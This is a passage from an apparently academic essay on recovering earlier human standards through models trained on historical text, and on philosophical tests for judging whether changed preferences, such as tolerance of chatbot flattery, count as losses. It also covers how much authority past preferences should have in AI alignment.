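Several groups have since trained models from scratch on old text. The best known is Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe in *Introducing talkie* (2026) as the largest they know of. It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. It was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. The researchers chose this cutoff because American copyright has expired on works published before then. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on web text so that others can compare the two.

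Old text is harder to learn from because it has to be scanned and transcribed, which introduces errors. In controlled tests, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions performed 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts.

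Some later knowledge still got into Talkie, which can give details of the Second World War and the division of Germany afterwards. Such leaks can come from misdated documents, or from modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

The conversational version of Talkie has had further modern influence. Levine and colleagues first trained it on etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and similar books. They then used Claude to judge its replies, and trained it on conversations with Claude. After the judging stage, an earlier, smaller Talkie wrote in listicles. A developer who wants to know what people in 1930 considered a tactful reply should therefore be wary of this version, because a 2026 assistant's idea of a good answer helped to shape it. The base model had none of this training, so it is safer for this purpose, but it is harder to question.

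*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) shows how badly dating old texts can go wrong. Liu wanted to train a model on Chinese texts written before 1840, but the available collections had no publication dates. A first attempt assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which put the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. After re-dating and cleaning the collection, Liu still found at least four books that appeared to be too late, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

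Liu also tested the cutoff by measuring how well the model predicted accounts of events from different years. Relative to a modern model, accounts of events after 1840 were about 38% harder for it to predict than accounts of events up to 1820. Modern models showed almost no such difference. But the difficulty began to rise around the 1820s, because the court chronicles in the training data stop in 1820. None of the tests revealed the later text that Liu knew was in the training data. A model can therefore pass a test of its cutoff and still have been trained on later text, so the training data need checking too.

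A model with a training cutoff in 2022 would avoid much of this trouble, since most of its text would have been digital from the start. Some suitable models already exist, although they are weak by current standards. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, so ChatGPT cannot have influenced its training text.

### Scoring a model of the past

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. The test has 866 questions based on 187 texts from the period, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. Some questions ask for facts as people then understood them, some ask the model to fill a gap in a passage, and others ask for a new piece of writing.

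Most of the harder questions specify a writer as well as a date. One asks how central Thomas Macaulay, a British official, was to the rise of Western education in India, as the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu might have answered in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had led the way. One of the wrong answers, taken from an 1882 colonial government report, credits Macaulay. Both answers are authentic period prose, so a model that had learned only how people wrote at the time could not choose between them.

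Where the researchers had access to a model's internal probabilities, they checked whether the model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. They also let models write freely and had Claude compare the results with authentic and wrong answers. For the harder writing questions, they turned these comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. They set the scale so that held-out authentic answers, scored as if a model had written them, averaged 90.

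| Model | Writing questions where the authentic answer was most probable | Score for free writing |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base version | 24.9% | 12.6 |
| Talkie, conversational version | 23.8% | 32.9 |
| Talkie's modern twin | 13.6% | not reported |
| GPT-4o | not measured | 26.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not measured | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | not measured | 71.7 |

Talkie scores highest on probability. Its lead over the twin is good evidence that the old text made the difference, since the two models share a design. But 24.9% is a low score, because each question had three to seven wrong answers and random guessing would succeed roughly 13% to 25% of the time. The twin can do worse than guessing because some of the wrong answers are in modern prose, to which it assigns higher probability.

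Frontier models are far ahead in free writing, though still well short of 90. GPT-6 Astra's style usually suggests a date within about four years of the right one. Exaggerations such as too many "thees" and "thous" or implausibly pious women give these models away. Telling a model who is supposed to be writing helps. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the wrong descriptions, its writing score fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

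The two scores measure different abilities. Suppose 70% of writers in 1910 disapproved of some practice and 30% approved. A model that always writes a convincing disapproving passage could get a perfect score for free writing, but you would learn nothing from it about the other 30%. A second model might write clumsy essays but give both opinions the right probabilities, which is what you need to estimate a past standard. Underwood and colleagues suggest measuring how the probability a model assigns to advice from a 1910 conduct book changes with the date, country or genre. They judge that no model they tested is good enough for this yet.

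Even when a model's probability for a sentence is accurate, it may be low because few people agreed with the sentence or because the wording is odd. A developer would have to test each opinion in several phrasings to check that the result held.

### Meeting a model from 1930

Models trained only on old text can also change what people believe about the past. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 adults in the United States and Britain talked to either Talkie or GPT-5.5. They then tried to predict how their model would complete four sentences about contested moral subjects, and got feedback after each attempt. Before and after, they rated on a 7-point scale how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

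| | Talkie, before | Talkie, after | GPT-5.5, before | GPT-5.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of people 100 years ago | 5.49 | 4.66 | 5.54 | 5.39 |
| People today minus people 100 years ago | −0.80 | 0.07 | −0.61 | −0.54 |

Perceived moral decline shrank by 0.79 points more in the Talkie group than in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15, d = 0.56). The reduction came entirely from lower ratings of the past, and ratings of people today did not change significantly in either group.

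This does not show that participants' views became more accurate. Mastroianni and Gilbert's evidence that the decline is an illusion begins in 1965, so it does not show how kind people were in the 1920s. The sentences concerned subjects such as interracial marriage, abortion and the spanking of children, and the two models' outputs took opposite sides on ten of the twelve sentences in the pool. People who learned that Talkie's output opposed interracial marriage may have concluded that its whole era was unkind. Participants' ratings of people 20 years ago also fell, from 5.62 to 5.24, although Talkie's training text ends long before then.

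The second survey followed within minutes, so the effect may not last. The study also had no group that read real documents from the 1920s, which might have worked just as well. The result is partly a warning for developers, because if a short session with a historical model can shift people's picture of the past this much, any errors in the model could shift it too. Raters should therefore make any judgments about the past before they use the model.

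### Four requirements, applied to one question

Yakura and colleagues set out four requirements for drawing conclusions from experiments like theirs, and these are also useful for a developer who wants to recover an old standard from a model. One of the sentences in their experiments came from a 1936 poll, which asked whether people approved of "a married woman earning money in business or industry" if her husband could support her. The researchers turned this into an unfinished sentence about a wife who takes paid work although her husband earns enough for both of them, with gaps for a verdict and a reason. If Talkie fills the first gap with "improper", the four requirements can help the developer judge what that shows about opinion in 1930.

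Historical grounding concerns the text behind the answer and whether independent evidence from the time agrees with it. Here the poll provides such evidence, which is rare. Yakura and colleagues compared Talkie's verdicts with the majority view on eight old poll questions, and Talkie matched the majority on five. Coin tosses would match five or more 36% of the time, so this is very weak support. The check is also imperfect because the poll came about six years after Talkie's cutoff. By then the Depression had made jobs scarce, which could have hardened opinion against wives who worked.

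The next requirement, temporal integrity, is that no later information enters the system people use. Talkie's leaked knowledge matters here because large numbers of married women took factory jobs during the Second World War, and knowing this could have affected its verdict. Asking the model what year it is, or telling it to stay in 1930, cannot show whether it did. A developer would have to search the training text for later material on women's work. It also matters which version of Talkie answered, because Claude helped train the conversational one. The paper is inconsistent on this point. One appendix describes the Talkie that participants used as instruction-tuned, while another says the historical model has no instruction tuning.

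Interaction specification requires researchers to report how they obtained the answer, because their choices can create a contrast between past and present. One wording of the married-women sentence made Talkie continue with a verb instead of a moral judgment, whatever prompt the researchers tried. For each sentence, they drew 25 completions with some randomness and one without, then chose one to show participants, giving priority to the most common position. Showing only one completion keeps the game manageable but discards information. If 14 of the 25 completions had expressed disapproval and 11 approval, participants might have seen only disapproval. A developer who wants to recover a standard should report all 25 and repeat the sampling with other wordings.

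Comparative attribution involves checking what else differs between the models. If GPT-5.5 approves of the woman's job and Talkie does not, the gap may reflect more than the passage of time. GPT-5.5 is far more capable, and OpenAI has trained it to behave as an assistant. It was also reluctant to take sides, so the researchers forced it to choose, which they did not do with Talkie. Participants also knew which model came from the past. Yakura and colleagues therefore attribute their result to the historical model as a whole, not to its cutoff alone. Talkie's modern twin would be a better comparison, though web pages differ from old books and patents in more than date. A series of models trained on the same kinds of text, with cutoffs a decade apart, would be better still. If approval of the woman's job rose steadily with later cutoffs, time would be the most likely explanation.

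### Whose standard the text records

Even a model that met all four requirements would reflect only what people published, and most people published nothing. *TIMECAPSULE* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) reports that parliamentary and legal documents make up 37% of the training text for its model of the years 1800 to 1875, and that "he", "him" and "his" appear about five times as often as "she", "her" and "hers". Servants and factory workers appear in such records, but usually in someone else's words.

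Uneven authorship can distort an estimate considerably. Suppose that 30% of men and 60% of women in some year approved of married women working, and that men wrote five-sixths of the surviving text. If everyone wrote what they thought, an estimate based on the text would be 35% approval (5/6 × 30% + 1/6 × 60%). In a population that was half women, the true figure would be 45%. Researchers can correct for this if they know each author's sex, but they can't correct for the absence of people who left no writing.

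What people write may also differ from what they think. An editor may print an unpopular view because it is provocative, and a letter-writer may praise a virtue out of politeness. The standards that matter most here are especially likely to be missing from old text, because people seldom write down what they treat as normal. If everyone in 1930 expected friends to point out their mistakes, few would have had reason to write about it. A researcher using a model trained on text from that period could then wrongly conclude that people cared little about frankness.

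Polls could show how large these errors are, but a developer who has a good poll doesn't need the model. The model is useful mainly where no poll exists, and its answers are hardest to check there. A developer could test it on a few hundred questions with known poll results, measure its typical error, and allow for an error of that size on questions that were never polled. Eight questions are far too few for this, and the models would need later training cutoffs because scientific polling began only in the mid-1930s.

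For now, models trained only on old text are most useful for suggesting where to look for evidence of earlier preferences. If a model trained on text from before November 2022 gives a high probability to people thanking a blunt critic, a developer can search old forums for real cases and count them. The count would be evidence of what people did at the time, even if the model turned out to be wrong.

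## Judging whether the difference is a loss

Suppose the old forum posts confirm that people before November 2022 usually thanked a blunt critic, and new surveys show that they now take offence. The developer knows both standards but not which is better. The change may be a loss, if people used to learn from criticism that they now avoid. It may be a gain, if the old forums were cruel and people have stopped putting up with it. People may also have learned something, for instance that criticism from strangers is often wrong. Or neither standard may be better, and manners have just changed, as when people stopped opening letters with "Dear Sir".

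Five tests can help tell these apart, though each has a serious weakness. Before using any of them, the developer needs to know that people really have changed their minds.

### Telling a change from noise

People often answer the same moral question differently a few days later. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues measured how often this happens. They asked participants which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and drinks per day before diagnosis. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six of those pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers reordered the facts and swapped the patients' positions so that people would not recognise a repeated pair. There were five sessions, spread over up to two weeks. Of the 1,410 participants,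 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

On average, participants departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. People who considered more facts changed their answers more often, as did those who took longer to decide.

These rates affect any comparison of answers from two dates. If a person departs from their usual choice at random 20% of the time, two of their answers to the same question will differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, even if their preferences have not changed. If they depart from it 6% of the time, the answers will differ 11% of the time.

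An increase in careless mistakes can also look like a change in preferences. Suppose 80% of raters really prefer the frank answer. If everyone picks the wrong answer by mistake 6% of the time, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 76% of the recorded choices will favour frankness. If everyone makes that mistake 20% of the time, perhaps because they are tired, the figure drops to 68%. A developer can check for this by showing raters some pairs twice in one sitting, when they are unlikely to revise their values. If answers differ more between sessions than within them, some raters have probably changed their minds.

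Keswani and colleagues did find signs of real change. They fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and the models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). People with less stable preferences were also harder to predict. The researchers trained models on individual participants' choices and tested them on unseen choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable in both their answers and their session models than for the 147 who were stable in both. The gap was smaller, at 5 points, for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, but that model made more errors for every group. For the least stable people, predictions usually got worse as more questions separated the predicted choice from the training data.

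The choices could not show why people had changed. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case a developer should prefer their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

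### What people who know both conditions prefer

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed a test for comparing two pleasures. If all or almost all of those who have experienced both prefer one, and not out of a sense of duty, it is the better pleasure. When a standard has shifted, the competent judges would be people who have lived under both the old and new conditions. A teenager who has confided only in chatbots may be content, but someone who has also had candid friends is better placed to compare the two.

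Even people who know both conditions are rarely neutral, because they live in one and remember the other. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) considers whether he would be better off as a great basketball player or a decent philosopher. As a player, he would have more athletic ambition and less love of philosophy, so the answer may depend on which version of him is judging. Nebel is inclined to think that a person's present attitudes can legitimately affect which life is better for them, in which case there may be no neutral judge.

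Mill knew that some people who have experienced both higher and lower pleasures choose the lower. He replied that they had usually lost the capacity for the higher pleasure through disuse. But anyone could use this reply to dismiss every judge who disagrees with them. A developer who suspects that people have lost a capacity should test for this directly, for example by checking whether they can still use blunt criticism to improve an essay.

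A better safeguard is to compare people who have moved in opposite directions. Some adults had candid friends first and flattering chatbots later. In time, others will grow up with flattering chatbots and then give them up. If both groups prefer the same condition, habit probably doesn't explain the preference. If each group prefers whatever it has now, the test is inconclusive.

The wording of the question matters too. Whitehead and Hare (2025), in *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, cite research showing that people in places where wolves never died out have more negative attitudes to wolves than people elsewhere. Yet they accept that wolves belong in the landscape, and they seem to tolerate more attacks on livestock. A survey that asked only whether they liked wolves would not show this.

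### Preferences that have adjusted to fewer options

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour grapes*, first published in 1983, Elster (2016) calls a preference formed this way an adaptive preference. If satisfying preferences is all that matters, the fox loses nothing when someone keeps him away from the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he could not have them, so his preference cannot justify keeping him away. Similarly, if a company replaces its telephone helpline with a chatbot and customers later say they prefer the chatbot, their preference is weak evidence that closing the line was right.

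But adjusting to limits is often sensible. Martha Nussbaum, whom Nebel cites, gives the example of a short child who hopes to become the world's best basketball player and would be better off with another ambition. When people knowingly shape their wishes to fit what is possible, Elster calls it character planning, and he does not think it harmful in the same way. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees but finds that Elster never clearly distinguishes character planning from adaptive preferences. The difference can't be that adaptive preferences form unconsciously, because hunger also arises unconsciously and nobody thinks it distorts a person's wish to eat.

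Colburn answers that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, which means the person cannot be aware of what explains them. The fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes were sour if he knew he believed it only because they were out of reach. The child, by contrast, can know exactly why she gave up basketball and still enjoy chess. This suggests we could check by telling people how their options narrowed and asking them again what they prefer.

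Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, doubts that any account based on autonomy can correctly identify adaptive preferences or guide public institutions. She argues that identifying these preferences requires a theory of what is good for people. Nussbaum has such a theory, a list of what every person should be able to do and be, including living in good health and having some control over their surroundings.

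Critics worry about who gets to apply a list like that. An outsider may mistake another culture's idea of a good life for a distorted preference, or fail to see that someone is making the best of bad conditions. A woman may stay with a domineering husband because she would lose her children if she left. She has adapted her choice to her situation, but she may still want to leave and believe he treats her unjustly. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) therefore separates adaptive beliefs, choices, desires and values.

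A developer can avoid much of this problem by asking about each separately and, where possible, offering the missing option again. If customers return to the telephone when the line reopens, the developer doesn't have to decide what they ought to want. Some people will still choose the narrower option. Khader's point then applies, because the developer cannot call their preference a loss without some view of what is good for them.

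### The reversal test

People may also favour a condition because it is the present one. Researchers offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with reliable service chose to keep it, and fewer than 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that group, 58% chose to keep their unreliable service, and fewer than 6% chose the reliable one. Bostrom and Ord (2006) cite this in *The Reversal Test* as part of their evidence that people have a status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are.

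They propose detecting the bias by considering a change in the opposite direction. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad if chatbots became either franker or less frank. That person is claiming that the present level of frankness is better than any level slightly above or below it. Few of the many possible levels can be best in this way, so the person owes an explanation. If they have none, we have reason to suspect bias.

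Bostrom and Ord discuss four possible explanations:

- Evolution may have already settled on the best level, as it probably has for the size of the human heart relative to the body.
- The cost of changing may outweigh the benefit.
- The change may risk more harm than it is likely to do good.
- The benefits may go only to people who would not otherwise exist, and perhaps we have no duty to create them.

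For chatbots, the cost of changing is the most plausible of these, since people have built habits around the present tone.

To account for such costs, Bostrom and Ord add a Double Reversal Test. In their example, a poison in the water supply will slightly damage everyone's brain, and a permanent gene therapy can offset the damage. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone will become cleverer than before unless somebody intervenes. If it would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this, it would probably have been good to raise intelligence in the first place.

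The same reasoning applies to frankness. Suppose colleagues stop criticising each other's work, and developers make chatbots franker to compensate. Later, colleagues become candid again. If nobody then wants the chatbots to go back to flattery, people were probably hearing too little criticism even before colleagues stopped giving it.

The reversal test can also expose nostalgia. Someone who wants to restore the bluntness of 2015 should be able to say why 1995 would not be even better. If their only reason is that they first went online in 2015, they have made the same mistake as Pauly's young scientists.

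In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they overlooked a way for defenders of the status quo to answer it. Nebel raises a deeper objection, based on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things even when we could replace them with something better. In the Bible, Job loses his children and later has ten more, who do not make up for those he lost. On this view, someone might resist both more and less frankness because either would damage a way of life they value.

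Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of a change can outweigh the reason to preserve what exists. Cohen's principle also helps little in judging a shift that has already happened. It gave people a reason to keep their friendships as they were before they relied on chatbots, but once they have built valuable lives around chatbots, it gives them a reason to keep those lives too.

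### Influence through reasons or around them

A chatbot might show a teacher good evidence that harsh comments discourage weaker students. If the teacher then prefers gentler feedback, the chatbot has influenced them by giving them a reason. Another chatbot might praise every draft a user writes until ordinary criticism stings. That user may also come to prefer gentler feedback, but without any reason for it.

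Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discovers that a pill caused the belief. The belief could still be true by luck, but the person no longer has grounds for holding it. Similarly, if flattery produced a new standard, people's acceptance of it is poor evidence that it is better than the old one, although it could still be better.

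Most standards come partly from imitation, upbringing and habit. Few people in 2015, for example, had reasoned their way to liking bluntness. If these influences were enough to discredit a standard, most standards would be discredited. Dale and Saad see a similar danger in arguments that evolution, rather than truth, shaped all our values. Such an argument could leave developers with nothing to align AI to, though they find arguments against particular values more plausible. A developer should therefore examine how both standards arose and look for an influence that discredits one but not the other.

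Colburn's idea of covert influence suggests an experiment. The developer could tell half of a group of regular users that their chatbot had been built to agree with them, then ask everyone to rate the same frank answers. If the users who were told rated the answers higher than the others did, their standard had depended on not knowing about the influence. If the ratings did not differ, the result would be harder to interpret, because people can keep a habit after learning where it came from.

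Influence can also be unfair even when it works by giving reasons. A chatbot can change people's views a lot with true arguments if it presents only those for one side.

### Outcomes that do not depend on the standard

Some things can get worse without people complaining, such as Twitter users' mood during recurring extreme temperatures, or how well people solve fraction problems alone after working with GPT-5. When people stay satisfied while their health or skill declines, they may be overlooking a loss because their standards have shifted.

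The measure must not itself be a rating, so a blood pressure reading is safer than asking people how healthy they feel.

We cannot determine which outcomes matter by measuring them, though. Someone who will always have AI may not care whether they can do fractions, and someone afraid of crime may gladly trade some privacy for safety. It is best to judge the change by outcomes that matter under both the old and new standards. People who want blunt feedback and people who want gentle feedback both want their essays to improve. If gentle feedback improves essays just as much, nothing has been lost on that measure. But some people value privacy for its own sake, and they could not conclude from any measure of health or skill that losing it was harmless.

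### Three cases

The table applies all five tests to three changes. For friendships, it assumes that sycophantic AI raised people's standards, which the three-week trial made plausible but did not prove.

| Test | Lower satisfaction with friends after sycophantic AI | Lower expectations of privacy | Acceptance of married women's paid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who know both conditions | Unclear: most adults have had friends without AI, but nobody has asked which standard they would keep | Unclear: many remember less surveillance, but they may have grown used to more | Probably a gain: few women who have had the choice would give it up |
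| Adjustment to fewer options | No sign of loss: users gained an option | Possible loss: surveillance is hard to avoid | Gain: wives gained an option, and some may earlier have adapted to not having it |
| Reversal test | Anyone who thinks earlier expectations were exactly right must explain why | Anyone who opposes both more and less surveillance must explain why | Little sign of bias: few people want to go back, and some want to go further |
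| Reasons | Possible loss: flattery is no reason to expect more of friends | Unclear: the surveys do not show why expectations fell | Mixed: people heard arguments, but also got used to seeing wives at work |
| Independent outcome | No loss found: emotional well-being did not differ after three weeks | No measure that everyone accepts | Gain: higher household income |

The results for friendships conflict. Flattery is a bad reason to expect more of a friend, but users had more options than before and no measured harm to their well-being. The developer has grounds to distrust the new standard, but not to conclude that it is worse. The dissatisfaction may still be a loss in itself, because if people enjoy the same friends less, they are worse off in one respect even if the friendships have not changed.

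With privacy, much depends on whether people have changed their predictions about what the police will do or their views about what is right. If only their predictions have changed, they may have lost some privacy, but by their own standards that is still a loss. A developer who trained a system on their predictions would wrongly teach it that they approve of what the police do.

The example of married women's work shows why a developer should not reject a standard because of how people came to hold it. Some people probably came to accept working wives because wartime employers needed them, or because they had got used to the idea. The change was still a gain, since women had more choice and their households had more money. If a developer had restored the standard of 1936 because of how the new one arose, the system would have disapproved of wives who took jobs.

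Counting how many tests point to a loss would therefore be a mistake. Evidence of adaptation or flattery shows how far to trust a preference, and the reversal test can reveal bias in whoever is judging. To call the change itself a loss, the developer needs evidence that people's lives got worse, either from experienced judges or from outcomes that matter under both standards. Without that evidence, the developer should leave the question undecided.

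### Whose past to restore

All of this assumes that the developer has picked the right past to compare with the present. Critics may object that any such choice is political. The dispute over returning lynx and wolves to Scotland, where neither has lived for at least three hundred years, strongly supports their objection. Some rewilding campaigners think people have learned to accept a depleted landscape. Many sheep farmers see reintroduction as a threat to their livelihoods and resent outsiders who tell them what the land should look like.

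We cannot decide which landscape to restore from history alone. People have been changing the British Isles for at least 40,000 years, since a time when elephants and rhinoceroses lived there. Someone who wants lynx back but not elephants needs a reason beyond lynx having once lived there. Whitehead and Hare argue that no baseline is desirable to everyone, and that some campaigners have used nostalgic pictures of the past against rural communities.

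The evidence can also be partisan. Most medieval records of wolves come from landowners, because the shepherds who lived alongside wolves usually could not write. In 2020, pollsters told 1,071 people that managing deer had cost a public forestry body almost £7 million in a year, and that lynx hunt deer. They then asked about a trial release of lynx, which 52% supported and 19% opposed. Campaigners cited this as evidence of widespread support, although lynx alone would be unlikely to reduce deer numbers by much.

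Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023) point out in *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* that choosing a starting date can imply that nothing earlier matters. In their example, colonisers justified taking land by describing it as pristine and the Indigenous people who had cared for it for thousands of years as primitive or destructive. A conservationist who restores that "untouched" landscape may repeat the injustice by leaving its people out.

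The blunt forums of 2015 raise the same problem on a smaller scale. People who found them unbearable had left or never joined, so the surviving posts reflect the standard of those who stayed. A developer who restored that standard for everyone would be siding with the people who stayed.

One baseline is not necessarily as good as another. Refusing to look at the past is also a political choice, and it favours whoever is comfortable now. Facts can rule out some claims on both sides. Each year Norway loses about 34 farm animals per wolf, while Sweden, which does more to protect its livestock, loses fewer than one. These figures give farmers good reason to worry about unprotected flocks, but they do not support the claim that predators must destroy sheep farming.

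Developers should make their choice of baseline easier to challenge by explaining why they chose the date, saying who is missing from the records, and consulting the people who would be worse off after a return to that baseline. They should also repeat the comparison with another date. If people's dislike of bluntness looks like a loss compared with 2015 but a gain compared with 2005, the developer should publish both results.

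## Deciding what authority earlier preferences have

A developer who has recovered an earlier standard, and perhaps found that people are worse off without it, still has users who no longer want it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. The assistant can't obey both instructions, and it is not obvious which has more authority.

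### Evidence and claims

Alice's first request might matter as evidence of what is good for her. She made it while thinking about her health, and she may have known how fast food makes her feel. An earlier preference used this way loses its force if her doctor finds that the food was never the problem.

Her request might also matter simply because it was her wish. When someone leaves a piano to a nephew, for example, the executor hands it over without asking whether the nephew is the best person to have it.

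Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives an example that helps to separate the two. Roshni's late grandmother put aside her painting and country walks to teach her poetry, music and mathematics. She wanted Roshni to go to university, though she never said so, and Roshni leans slightly against going. If the grandmother's wish were only evidence that education is valuable, it would be equally good evidence whether or not she had given anything up. Pettigrew expects us to agree that her sacrifices make it more reasonable for Roshni to take the wish into account, which would mean that the wish is more than evidence.

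People seldom consult their past preferences as evidence because they assume their present view already includes what they had learned. A shifted baseline can make that assumption false. Someone who has forgotten what candid friends were like has lost that evidence, and someone who came to dislike criticism because a chatbot flattered them may never have weighed it. An earlier preference is therefore most useful as evidence when the person lost it for no reason of their own.

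It also matters whose preference it was, because arguments about past selves may not apply to past generations. Alice gave both instructions herself and will live with the result of either, but a person who died in 1960 has no such connection to a teenager in 2026.

### Only present preferences count

The best argument for this view is that people can only decide from their present point of view. You can sensibly say "it is raining, though I used to think it wasn't", but not "it is raining, though I don't believe it is". Parfit (1984) makes the same point about ideals in *Reasons and Persons*. A person who wants to act on the right values can only act on the ones they now believe to be right.

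In other cases, counting past wishes seems silly. The philosopher Richard Hare wanted to be an engine driver when he was a small boy. If someone offers him the job at 18, just as he is about to start a doctorate in Greek literature, should the boy's ambition count? Richard Brandt, another philosopher, thought it strange to decide even partly by what one wanted ten years ago.

Bill is an apparent counterexample to the view that only present preferences count. He has valued facing death without religion all his adult life, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. The view seems to imply that he should call one, which many people find hard to accept. Pettigrew replies that Bill's values may not have changed. Terror may instead be tempting him to act against them, as a box of chocolates tempts someone who still cares about their health. Pettigrew compares Bill with Brenda, an atheist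 who converts after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on the way home. Few people would object to Brenda calling a priest, because her values have changed.

A developer who accepts this view therefore cannot rely only on a user's latest click. Someone who turns to a flattering chatbot late at night, and the next day wishes they had phoned a friend instead, may be more like Bill than Brenda.

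The view works less well when people don't notice that their preferences have changed. Parfit considers people who regard a change in their own ideals as a corruption. They should give more weight to what they used to value, but he points out that they still believe in the old ideal, even if they care about it less, so their present beliefs already support it. Someone who hasn't noticed their baseline shift has no such belief, and a developer who looks only at present preferences will find nothing wrong.

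### Desires that were meant to last

Parfit calls some desires conditional on their own persistence. If you want to swim when the moon rises, for example, you probably want to do so only if you still feel like it then. Parfit says that you can obviously ignore such a desire once it has gone.

Other desires don't depend on their own persistence. Parfit imagines working for fifty years to save Venice and paying regularly into a fund for it. Throughout that time, he wants the city saved even if he later stops caring about it. Then a new passion takes over and he does stop caring. Parfit asks whether he still has any reason to keep paying.

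His answer depends partly on how the desire ended. If he decided that Venice was not worth saving, he can reasonably ignore the old desire, because it rested on a judgement he now rejects. But people also lose desires without rejecting the judgements behind them. From the age of 7 to 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, whatever he might want later. He lost the desire but never came to think less of poetry.

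Suppose that what is best for a person is whatever best fulfils their desires over their whole life, regardless of when they have them. Parfit, who once wanted to be a poet, would then have a strong reason to write poems now, even though he no longer has any desire to. He says that most of us would find this hard to believe, and he uses it as an objection to the theory. But dismissing past desires also raises a problem. If a desire can count for nothing because it is past, it is unclear why a future desire should count, since it isn't present either. A developer who ignores what users once wanted, but appeals to what they will be glad of later, needs to explain why the two should be treated differently.

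Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, doubts Parfit's case for indifference to desires we no longer care about. *Prudence and past selves* (2017) argues that people can benefit their past selves.

Even if some past desires still have authority, many of the preferences in old training data probably do not. Parfit observes that when people want something for the satisfaction it will bring, they often want it only on the condition that the desire lasts. A liking for short answers or a cheerful tone is probably of this kind. Ideals don't have this condition. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) wants to be honest in the future even if he has become dishonest by then. Developers can find out which kind of preference they are recording by asking, "If you later stopped minding flattery, would you still want your assistant to be honest with you?" They have to ask when they record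 the preference, since a person who has stopped minding flattery may not remember what they would have answered.

### Weighing past and present together

Pettigrew suggests treating a person as a group whose members are their past, present and future selves. Each self scores the options, and the person chooses the option with the highest weighted average. Suppose someone is choosing between dinner with friends and an evening with an AI companion. Their past self scores dinner 8 and the companion 3. Their present self scores them 5 and 6. If the past self has weight w and the present self has the rest,

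dinner = 8w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 3w

companion = 3w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 3w.

Dinner wins when 5 + 3w is greater than 6 − 3w, which means when w is greater than one sixth.

| Weight of the past self | Dinner with friends | Evening with the companion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 1/10 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 1/6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 1/2 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

The past self needs so little weight because it had a 5-point preference, while the present self prefers the companion by only 1 point.

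Even a rule that sounds neutral, such as counting every year of adult life equally, doesn't settle how much weight the old standard should get, because we still have to choose which years to count. Take a 27-year-old who held the old standard from 18 to 23, has held the new one for four years, and expects to keep it for another 41. If we count only the years so far, the old standard gets 5/9 of the weight and dinner wins. If we count the whole expected adult life, it gets 5/50, or one tenth, and the companion wins.

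The scores may not be comparable either. If the past self tended to give extreme scores, and would have given 6 and 4 on the present self's scale, the threshold rises from one sixth to one third. Anchoring vignettes from the earlier date could help put both sets of scores on the same scale, but they would not determine how much weight the past self's scores should get.

Pettigrew accepts that rationality places few constraints on how a person weights their different selves. He does not think it requires equal weights, because that requirement could alienate people from their own decisions. He suggests giving more weight to selves who are more closely connected to the present one, for example through shared memories or values. This is awkward for shifting baselines because the more someone's values have changed, the less weight their earlier self gets.

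He does argue for one moral constraint, the Beneficiary Principle, under which you owe your past selves' preferences some weight if you now justly benefit from sacrifices they made. His example is Blandine, who spent years preparing for a life in music and missed evenings with her schoolfriends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study particle physics. She has a university place because of that earlier work, so Pettigrew thinks she must give her past preferences some weight, though they need not decide the matter.

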